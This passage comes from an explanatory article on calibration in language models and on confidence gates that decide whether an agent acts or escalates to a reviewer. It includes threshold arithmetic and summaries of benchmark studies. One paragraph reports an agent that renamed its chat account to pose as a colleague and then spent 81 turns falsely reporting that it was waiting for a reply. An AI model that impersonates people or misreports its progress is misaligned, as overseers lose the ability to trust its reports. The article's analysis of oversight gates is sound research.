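| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 100% |

GPT-5 was underconfident by 2 points on 500 medical questions and overconfident by 50 points on altered versions of the same questions. A correction fitted to its answers on the originals would have raised its confidence slightly, making its overconfidence on the altered versions worse. Knowing that a question is medical is evidently not enough to determine even whether the model's confidence should be raised or lowered.

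The altered test is somewhat unfair. Deleting the right drug doesn't make the description of the patient insufficient, so a model able to identify the right drug could reasonably reject the new option and pick the closest drug left. But the wording doesn't justify near-certainty in that choice. Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration worsen in a similar way when they replaced an option with "none of the above".

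The researchers also left the questions intact and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, with GPT-5's falling from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings didn't remove any information and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same too.

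### What AA-Omniscience can show about law and science

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that covers more fields. Its original 6,000 questions span 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions ask for short facts, such as the county where a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case was located. Models answer without search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

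The test doesn't ask for a confidence number. It uses the decision to answer as evidence of whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none. The overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$, it equals

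$$100\,[\,a - h(1-a)\,]$$

A right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. An overconfident model will answer too often, but so will a model that ignores the instruction. The hallucination rate is therefore an indirect measure of confidence.

Across the six domains in the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in three (law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences), Grok 4 in two (health, and science, engineering and mathematics), and GPT-5.1 in one (business). Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

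These rankings are weak evidence of domain-dependent miscalibration, because the index combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses when it doesn't know. A model with 50% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate scores 20, and so does one with 30% accuracy and a rate of about 14%. A model could therefore lead in law because it knows more law or because it guesses less. The published chart also scales each domain from its own best score to its own worst, so it shows which model scores best in law but not whether that model guesses more in law than in science.

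Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing public questions and ones that had become too easy, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index of 46 implies a hallucination rate of about 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places for accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

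*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original test. New questions are unlikely to account for a fall from 88% to 11%, so a developer can apparently greatly change how readily its models guess. The error measured in a domain for one release may not hold for the next. The new results include another chart of domains and one of programming languages, but both use the same relative scaling, and neither establishes how much any one model's readiness to guess varies between fields.

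### The Dunning–Kruger effect in code models

One group of researchers has looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect in language models, using programming languages as the domains. The effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999, is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. One explanation is that judging work takes the same skill as doing it, so someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't spot their own grammatical mistakes.

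The hard–easy effect is about differences between harder and easier tasks, whereas the Dunning–Kruger effect is about differences between weaker and stronger people on the same tasks. They overlap because a test is difficult for people who are bad at it.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, ranging from Mistral 7B and Phi-3 to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measured both absolute and relative confidence. Absolute confidence was a number from 0 to 1 that the model stated. For relative confidence, the researchers showed a model pairs of questions, asked which one it was more confident of answering, and converted its choices into scores with rating systems like those used for chess players.

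They report that Mistral and Phi-3 were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

The plots support these claims better than the statistics do. In the main correlations, "overestimation" is absolute confidence minus relative confidence, which doesn't involve accuracy. Its correlations with accuracy are also positive, so this kind of overestimation grows as models do better, the reverse of a Dunning–Kruger effect. The study also reports identical values for languages and for models, but a correlation of 0.775 with a p-value of about two in 100 million is possible only across the 37 languages, not across the six models. The results for specially trained models and for writing code use the same measure of overestimation,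 so they add no support for the claims.

Relative confidence comes from having a model compare questions in pairs, which produces a ranking. Converting that ranking to a scale from 0 to 1 tends to put the average confidence near the middle, whatever the model's accuracy. A strong model will then look underconfident and a weak one overconfident, even if both judge themselves perfectly.

The plots of absolute confidence avoid that problem but still face the objection that the effect is only regression toward the mean. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. Luck in the scores can't explain much of it. The researchers used 1,000 questions for each of 25 languages, which keeps the standard deviation from chance below 2 points. Ceylon had only 90 questions, so its score could easily be off by 5 points, but that error is still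 small if the gap is large.

Population regression is harder to dismiss, because it would persist however many questions each language had. Confidence that barely varies between languages would be enough to produce the pattern, even if the model weren't especially bad at judging its COBOL answers. Kruger and Dunning's kind of explanation also requires the model to be worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in languages it knows poorly. The study doesn't report AUROC by language, and if it did, Fleming and Lau's caution about comparing AUROC between easy and hard tasks would apply.

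Whatever the cause, a language's rarity would be a convenient warning sign of overconfidence, since public rankings list how popular each language is. The study reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between those rankings and overconfidence, but the table labels the latter "perceived performance", so it is unclear what was correlated with the rankings.

### Domains where accuracy is equal

The results for GPT-5 on altered medical questions and for code models on rare languages could both have arisen because accuracy changed a great deal and confidence changed too little. If that were always the cause, the effect of domain would just be the effect of difficulty, and $\delta_D$ would be zero.

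Two of Michael and colleagues' question sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, were almost equally easy for their models, but the models were much more underconfident on reading comprehension, by more than noise at the top of the scale could explain. Something other than accuracy lowered confidence on the reading questions. It may have been the subject or the long passages, but one pair of question sets can't separate the two.

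Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability and asked them to describe its likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They kept the estimates constant and changed only the context, so the event might be a flood, a patient's cancer, an allergic reaction to a drug, a winning bet, a restaurant recommendation or a sighting of the northern lights.

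The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, and penalized models for leaving phrases unused. Context changed most models' scores, but no context raised or lowered every model's score, and grouping the contexts by stakes didn't reveal a pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and was almost unaffected by context. For the other models, giving the probability outright reduced the differences between contexts but didn't improve the scores overall.

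The experiment shows that subject matter can change how a model expresses a fixed probability. It doesn't measure the models' confidence in their own answers, because they were describing someone else's forecast. If that confidence behaves the same way, $\delta_D$ exists but differs from model to model, and nobody could predict it from the name of the field.

The existing evidence is consistent with difficulty playing a large role in miscalibration and domain a smaller one. A direct test would take one model, match law and software questions by how often it answers them correctly over repeated attempts, and compare its stated confidence on the matched questions. AA-Omniscience has suitable questions, but its published results so far record only whether models chose to answer.

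### Domains that are hard to see

Even if a domain is only a stand-in for difficulty, it can help a confidence gate, as long as people draw its boundaries in the right places. Human intuition about what is easy can be a poor guide. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

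The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and four close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Someone who judged these tasks by how hard they looked would wrongly class the mug task as safe.

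The boundaries between the skills weren't obvious either. Kelly and colleagues started with model failures shared on social media and sorted them into five broad areas, such as arithmetic and visual perception. In a pilot set of 500 questions, they found that a single question often mixed several skills. They ended up with 23 separate skills, 20 of which appear in the final test.

The error rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. The test also measures consistency, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether the models were overconfident about the mugs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) selects questions differently, on the principle that how easy a question is for people should be established independently of how models do. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876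 visual questions, which cover 21 kinds of task, including reading text in images and tracking objects.

Dividing tasks into finer domains would help find such weaknesses but makes each domain harder to measure. If a model's true accuracy in a domain is 80%, estimating it to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 checked answers. For 42 topics, as in AA-Omniscience, that is more than 10,000 answers. With only 100 answers per topic, chance alone would typically make a perfectly calibrated model appear off by about 10 points in its worst topic. The public sample of AA-Omniscience has about 14 questions per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it to compare domains.

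A second model used to find the first one's weak areas may share them. If it checks the first model's reading of an image, for example, it may well make the same mistake. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the image didn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

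## What goes wrong when confidence decides whether an agent acts

The right threshold for a confidence gate depends on two costs. Let $c_w$ be the cost of a wrong action and $c_\ell$ the cost of escalating, which is mostly the reviewer's time. If an agent has a chance $p$ of being right, acting alone costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. Acting is therefore at least as cheap as escalating when

$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_\ell, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

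*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule in this form for language-model agents. The threshold is 50% if a bad merge costs twice as much as a review, 75% if it costs four times as much, and 90% if it costs ten times as much.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace classifiers that can decline to answer to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also connect their version to Charles Elkan's 2001 work on decisions where some errors are worse than others.

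The rule assumes that escalated decisions always turn out right. If a share $e$ of them still go wrong, the expected loss from escalating is $c_\ell + e\,c_w$ and the threshold drops by $e$. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, the 75% threshold becomes 70%.

Deciding whether an agent should act doesn't require an exact probability, only whether that probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A calibration error therefore matters only if it puts a task on the wrong side of the threshold.

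### A constant error

Suppose an agent's confidence is always too high by the same amount $\mu$, so that it reports $p + \mu$ when its true chance of success is $p$. A gate set at $\tau^*$ then lets the agent act whenever $p \ge \tau^* - \mu$. With 10 points of overconfidence, a 75% gate works like a 65% gate. If the loss from escalating is 1, the expected loss from acting on a task with a 70% chance of success is 1.2, so overconfidence adds 0.2 to the expected loss on that task. The agent still escalates tasks at 50% and acts on tasks at 90%, as it would if it were calibrated.

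When bias puts a task on the wrong side of the threshold, the added loss is $c_w$ times the distance between $p$ and $\tau^*$, so near misses add little. Suppose true chances of success are spread evenly from 50% to 100% and an error is as bad as four escalations. If each escalation counts as a loss of 1, always acting and always escalating both give an average loss of 1 per task, and a perfect gate gives 0.75. A bias of 5 points in either direction adds 0.01 to the perfect gate's loss, 10 points add 0.04 and 20 points add 0.16. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias, although it rises only if some tasks lie in the affected range.

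A team that knows the bias can remove the loss by moving the threshold to $\tau^* + \mu$, which is 85% in the first example. This fails when the new threshold would exceed 100%. If the right threshold is 95% and the bias is 10 points, for example, the new one would have to be 105%. The agent can't report more than 100%, so it reports 100% for every task whose true chance of success is 90% or more, and no threshold can separate the tasks at 95% or above from the rest.

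A confidence score can also be on the wrong scale. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, studied a controller that picks one of 729 ways to set up an agent's prompt, and used the probability of its pick as the confidence score. The score averaged 0.0014, or about 1 in 729, while about 60% of the tasks succeeded. Any gate with an ordinary threshold would escalate every task. A much lower threshold would help only if tasks with higher scores succeeded more often. Paul suggests rescaling the score or replacing it.

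### Confidence that changes too little with difficulty

The hard–easy effect isn't a constant error, because its sign depends on the task. On LifeEval, the age-at-death test, the line through the averages that Michael and colleagues found for the narrowest and widest margins is roughly

$$\text{stated} = 0.29 + 0.56 \times \text{true}$$

and stated and true values are equal near 66%. The table gives the true chance of success a task needs before a gate opens. The last column adds 15 points of general overconfidence to the line.

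| Cost of an error, in escalations | Correct threshold | Gate opens at a true chance of | With 15 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | 75% | 82% | 55% |
| 6.7 | 85% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | never | 82% |

The same pattern in confidence makes the agent escalate needlessly at high thresholds and act rashly at low ones. At an 85% threshold, the agent acts only on tasks that are certain to succeed, and at 90% it never acts. If an error is ten times as bad as an escalation, acting on a task with a 99% chance of success has an expected loss of 0.1, but the agent escalates it at a loss of 1. At a 50% threshold, the agent acts on a task with a 38% chance of success. If an error is twice as bad as an escalation, acting on that task has an expected loss of 1.24, compared with 1 for escalating it.

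That error is fairly safe, because the agent acts rashly only where mistakes do little harm. General overconfidence removes that protection. With 15 points added to its stated confidence, the agent passes the 90% gate when its actual chance of success is 82%, and the expected loss from acting is then 1.8 times the loss from escalating. Such overconfidence occurs outside LifeEval. On the logic problems in LSAT-AR, the seven weaker models averaged 78% confidence and 37% accuracy. A model that reported 78% on every problem and got 37% right would pass a 75% gate each time, with an expected loss per problem 2.5 times that of escalating.

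Moving the threshold would also repair this error if the line were exact. The 50% gate would move up to 57% and the 90% gate down to 79%. But the line is an average of 11 very different models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, and a gate on a constant score can only let through everything or nothing.

### Two domains behind one gate

The model from the earlier example reports 80% confidence on everything but is right on 95% of database queries and 65% of tax questions. If it handles equal numbers of each, its average loss per task is as follows, measured in units of the loss from one escalation.

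| Cost of an error | Threshold | One gate for both domains | Best choice in each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 98% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 75%, the gate lets the agent act on every task, including tax questions, which each lose the equivalent of 1.4 reviews. At 90%, it escalates every task, including queries that the agent could have handled at a loss of 0.5 reviews. The miscalibration causes no loss at 50% or 98%, because the right action is then the same in both domains. At the 75% threshold it loses 0.2 reviews per task, so a team that makes fifty such decisions a day and spends half an hour on each review loses the equivalent of five hours of reviewing a day.

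The best policy here sorts cases by subject rather than by confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of filter a separated rejector, because it decides whether to reject a case before the model makes a prediction. It works with any model, avoids running the model on rejected cases, and makes the reason for each rejection obvious. But it can't use information from the model's output about a particular case.

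A single confidence threshold does worse when miscalibration differs so much between domains that the agent is more confident on tasks it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 4 and an escalation a penalty of 1, and the agent's work is split equally between two domains.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
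| Stated confidence | 68% | 77% | 72.5% |
| Cost of always acting | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Cost of always escalating | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost with a 75% gate | 1.0 (escalates) | 1.8 (acts) | 1.4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 0.4 (acts) | 1.0 (escalates) | 0.7 |

The confidence gate results in twice as much loss as the best policy, and more loss than having no gate. It sends the safe work to a person and lets the agent do the risky work alone. A check for overconfidence across all the work combined would find none.

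No single threshold fixes this. With a threshold of 68% or below, the agent acts on everything and the loss is 1.1. With one above 77%, it escalates everything and the loss is 1.0. Thresholds in between give a loss of 1.4. Rescaling the confidence scores doesn't help either if it preserves their order, which has an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance. Shifting the threshold for each domain by the error in that domain, to 53% for A and 97% for B, reduces the loss to 0.7.

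Errors as large as those in this invented example do occur. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalations that its estimates of its own accuracy were as much as 38 points too low on loan applications and 27 points too high on comment moderation. With errors that large, an agent choosing between the two tasks by confidence would pick moderation unless its true chance of success on the loan task was more than 65 points higher.

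According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and they proposed several thresholds tied to the classes in the data. Setting a separate threshold for each domain applies the same idea to kinds of task instead of kinds of answer.

### When good ranking is enough

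The reversed example fails because confidence ranks the tasks in the wrong order. When the order is right, a gate can work well even with badly calibrated confidence scores. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several confidence scores for the answers of a 2-billion-parameter model. The 10,705 test questions were almost all reading comprehension, and the model got 81% of them right. For each score, the researchers looked for a threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and measured the share of answers it accepted.

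| Score | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Separate decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but was the least useful score. It took only eight different values, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy, which keeps ECE low but makes the answers nearly impossible to rank. The trained classifier was underconfident but ranked answers well. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve from scores to probabilities, cut the classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

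A confidence threshold can be chosen without calibrated probabilities. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had a small and a large model grade the same 2,100 items, tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on the small model's confidence, and picked the cheapest one that kept the combined grades almost as good as the large model's. Calibration isn't needed because the procedure uses only the order of the confidence scores, but it fails when the scores are too close together.

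The classifier needs labeled examples from the work the gate will handle. Alves and Vermeersch applied theirs unchanged to six new sets of questions. It still ranked answers fairly well, with a pooled AUROC of 0.83. But accuracy among answers that scored above 0.5 fell from 95% to 88%, and a new threshold that restored 95% accuracy accepted only 20.7% of answers. The drop was partly because the new questions were harder for the model, which got 65% of them right.

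REFLEX, a system Wu and Lim built for agents that use tools, is a stronger case for ranking (*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, 2026). At each step, a fast model called Jev picks from a fixed list of actions and gives a confidence score. If the score is at least 0.5, the system carries out the action. Otherwise it escalates the step to a larger, better language model instead of a person.

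Jev's calibration was mediocre, with an ECE of 0.129. Yet on a benchmark of 100 simulated tasks, 250 of the 251 decisions that the gate accepted were valid, and the exception was harmless. Wu and Lim also found that the error rate among accepted decisions, averaged over gate settings, was 0.019, compared with 0.145 for escalating the same number at random. REFLEX completed 95% of the tasks with 1.12 calls to the large model per task, whereas the large model alone completed 88% with 4.10 calls. Since 99.6% of the accepted decisions were valid, nearly all the miscalibration among them must have been underconfidence, which does no harm once the gate has accepted a decision.

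Raising the threshold to 0.9 nearly doubled the calls to the large model and reduced success to 88%. Escalating more often isn't necessarily safer when the model or person taking over the decision also makes mistakes.

The good ranking didn't extend to every kind of decision. On an outside benchmark of function calls, Jev chose the right function 98.4% of the time, but it correctly decided whether to call a function only 52% of the time. Its incorrect calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so a gate at 0.7 would let many of them through. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used Jev to grade work against rubrics, the AUROC of its confidence was only 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets of items. The mistakes Jev shared with the larger judge behind it were concentrated in Jev's most confident verdicts. A gate would accept those verdicts, and escalating them to the larger judge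 wouldn't have corrected the mistakes.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at ranking its decisions by confidence. *System Switch* (2026) passed the least confident decisions of several fast game-playing models to a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate models without special training, using confidence to choose which decisions to pass on was no better than choosing at random.

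### Groups that a gate makes worse off

Even a confidence score that ranks cases well overall can rank them badly within one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers that abstain below a confidence threshold, using five datasets where earlier models had learned misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Treated patients often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

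Raising the threshold increased average accuracy on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained little or lost:

- On photographs sorted by hair color, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so the classifier's most confident answers about this group were the most likely to be wrong.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
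- On pairs of sentences, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier abstained on half of all cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which is its confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A gate removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at +1 in one group and −0.25 in the other. The classifier is right 84% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. If it abstains on every answer with a margin between −1 and +1, its accuracy rises to 96% in the first group and drops to 32% in the second. Accuracy drops in the second group because its confident answers are wrong more often than the uncertain ones the gate removes.

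Per-domain thresholds can't always prevent this. Jones and colleagues defined their groups partly by the correct answer, as in "patients with fluid but no tube", so nobody can tell which group a new patient belongs to. They instead trained the classifier to be about equally accurate in every group before adding the gate, and abstaining then helped every group. This training requires group labels in the data. The experiments used older classifiers, but the argument about margins isn't specific to them.

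### A gate selects errors in its own favor

Random errors in confidence don't average out when an agent acts only if its confidence is high enough, as the rain forecaster's reports of 90% showed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the effect for a system that accepts a change to itself whenever the measured benefit is positive. If the change actually does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement error, the error averages zero across all measurements but about 1.53 standard deviations across those that lead the system to accept the change.

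The same arithmetic applies when an agent acts only if its reported confidence passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the true chance of success on each task is 65%, and the agent's reports are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 16% of the tasks pass. Their average reported confidence is 80%, but the agent still succeeds on only 65% of them.

How much damage this does depends on the mix of tasks that reach the gate. If nine tasks in ten have a 65% true chance of success and the rest have an 85% chance, the tasks that pass have an average confidence of 83% but a success rate of 72%, which is below the threshold. If the two kinds are equally common, the average confidence is 87% and the success rate is 82%. A gate is therefore least reliable in domains where most tasks should be escalated.

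Strict calibration would prevent this, because the success rate above any confidence threshold would equal the average confidence above that threshold. Confidence reports that are right only on average for each task don't have this property.

Even strict calibration can fail when an agent produces several answers and submits the one with the highest score. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to score other models' answers. Taken individually, answers with scores of 80% to 90% were right 92% of the time. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of 32 answers, those in the same range were right 78% of the time, because a wrong answer is more likely to get a high score by luck when there are many attempts.

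Zhuang and colleagues first calibrated the scores on individual answers and then selected the best of 16. The selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 combinations of answering and scoring models. The researchers also used a statistical test to find thresholds that should keep the error rate below 5%. After selection, thresholds set on individual answers missed that target in 44 of 67 combinations, while thresholds set on the selected answers never missed it. They therefore recommend calibrating on the output of the whole procedure, which reduced the gaps between confidence and accuracy to less than 3 points across 184 settings. On unfamiliar datasets, however, up to 6 points of overconfidence remained.

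### Small errors over many steps

An agent makes many decisions in one job. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the assumption that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, so a job of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. The job's chance of success falls below half after 69 steps if $p$ is 99%, and after 139 steps if $p$ is 99.5%.

Errors in confidence grow in the same way. For example, an agent might believe that each step has a 99% chance of success when the true chance is 98%.

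| Steps | Agent's estimate for the job | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

If an agent reports 99% confidence in each step but succeeds 98% of the time, its overconfidence would be hard to detect. Over 20 steps, the gap grows to 15 points (82% versus 67%), so a rule requiring 75% confidence in the whole job would let the agent act when it shouldn't. Requiring 75% confidence in each step wouldn't help, because every step would pass however long the job is. For a 50-step job to have a 75% chance of success, each step would need a 99.4% chance. Chat models usually report confidence in multiples of 5, which is far too coarse to distinguish 99.4% from 98%.

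Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. They can retry a failed call or change a plan, so one failed step needn't ruin the job. Lin and colleagues note that it may not be clear whether a step succeeded until later events show its effects. Errors can also persist. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested 10 models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths, and average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, had a 22% success rate on long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted by assuming independent steps.

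The study concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, and suggests that errors cluster within a run. Its averages don't support a faster fall as a general rule. The calculation for Qwen3 30B treats a long task as four short ones. Applied to the models' average short-task score, it would predict about 34% success on long tasks, but the models averaged 51%. Clustering alone would also make whole jobs succeed more often than independence predicts, because the failures would fall in fewer jobs. A result below the prediction suggests that steps become less reliable as a job goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law, and describes the alternative as runs that either go well or derail completely.

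A single mistaken belief can derail a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable if the question went to the right person, so a gate that checked each turn separately would probably not have stopped the agent.

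Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors and recover. But it suggests that many agents kept going despite having the evidence they needed to lower their confidence.

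## How well agents predict their own success

An agent's task succeeds or fails only at the end, after dozens of commands and edits, whereas a factual answer is right or wrong as soon as a model writes it. The agent often can't see the standard it will be judged by, such as hidden tests, and one missed edge case can fail a whole patch. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), this is why models' confidence is reliable for a single requirement of a patch but not for the whole patch.

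The same agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models make 32 attempts at each of 189 command-line tasks. The largest model, GLM-5.2, solved one task in 29 of 32 attempts, so its best possible forecast for a single attempt at that task was about 91%.

Once an agent has started a task, the useful estimate is the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that asking whether the current step is correct often makes little sense, because many routes lead to a solution. Confidence may be higher in successful runs because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well or because the run is almost over. An ordinary AUROC doesn't separate these causes, but someone deciding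 whether to abandon an attempt and start again needs to know whether it is going well. In Hathidara's three simulated environments, step number and output length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

### Estimates before and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterward, it could also see the finished patch, but not the test results. In a third version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

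| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. With 100 tasks, luck moves a success rate by about 5 points, while the gaps between estimated and actual success after the work range from 34 to 55 points. The estimates also scored worse than reporting 50% for every task, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The best (lowest) score in the experiment was 0.26, for Claude after a bug hunt.

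After an ordinary review, 72% of the agents' estimates for failed patches put the chance of success at 70% or higher. A rule that merged patches at or above that threshold would therefore have accepted nearly three-quarters of the failed patches.

The evidence on discrimination is much weaker, because 100 tasks with as few as 22 successes are too few to estimate AUROC precisely. For estimates made after the work, the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include chance (0.5), but also values that would indicate a moderately useful ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

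The study's most surprising result is that all three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it. This is hard to interpret for the same reason. The intervals before the work were 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, which overlap heavily with those after it. Even if seeing the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would all have the same direction a quarter of the time.

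Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent becomes more confident when it sees a plausible patch. Before starting a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

### What a bug hunt adds

The bug-hunting prompt lowered overconfidence for every model. In one case, a patch added a missing field to a library catalog's search. An ordinary reviewer called it a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug hunter noticed that a later function would drop the field from the results and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail.

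But when most patches fail, any prompt that lowers all the estimates will improve calibration, even if the agent has learned nothing about individual patches. To check whether the agent had learned anything about them, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on patches that worked and on patches that failed.

| | Drop on working patches (points) | Drop on failed patches (points) | p-value for the difference |
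|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 |

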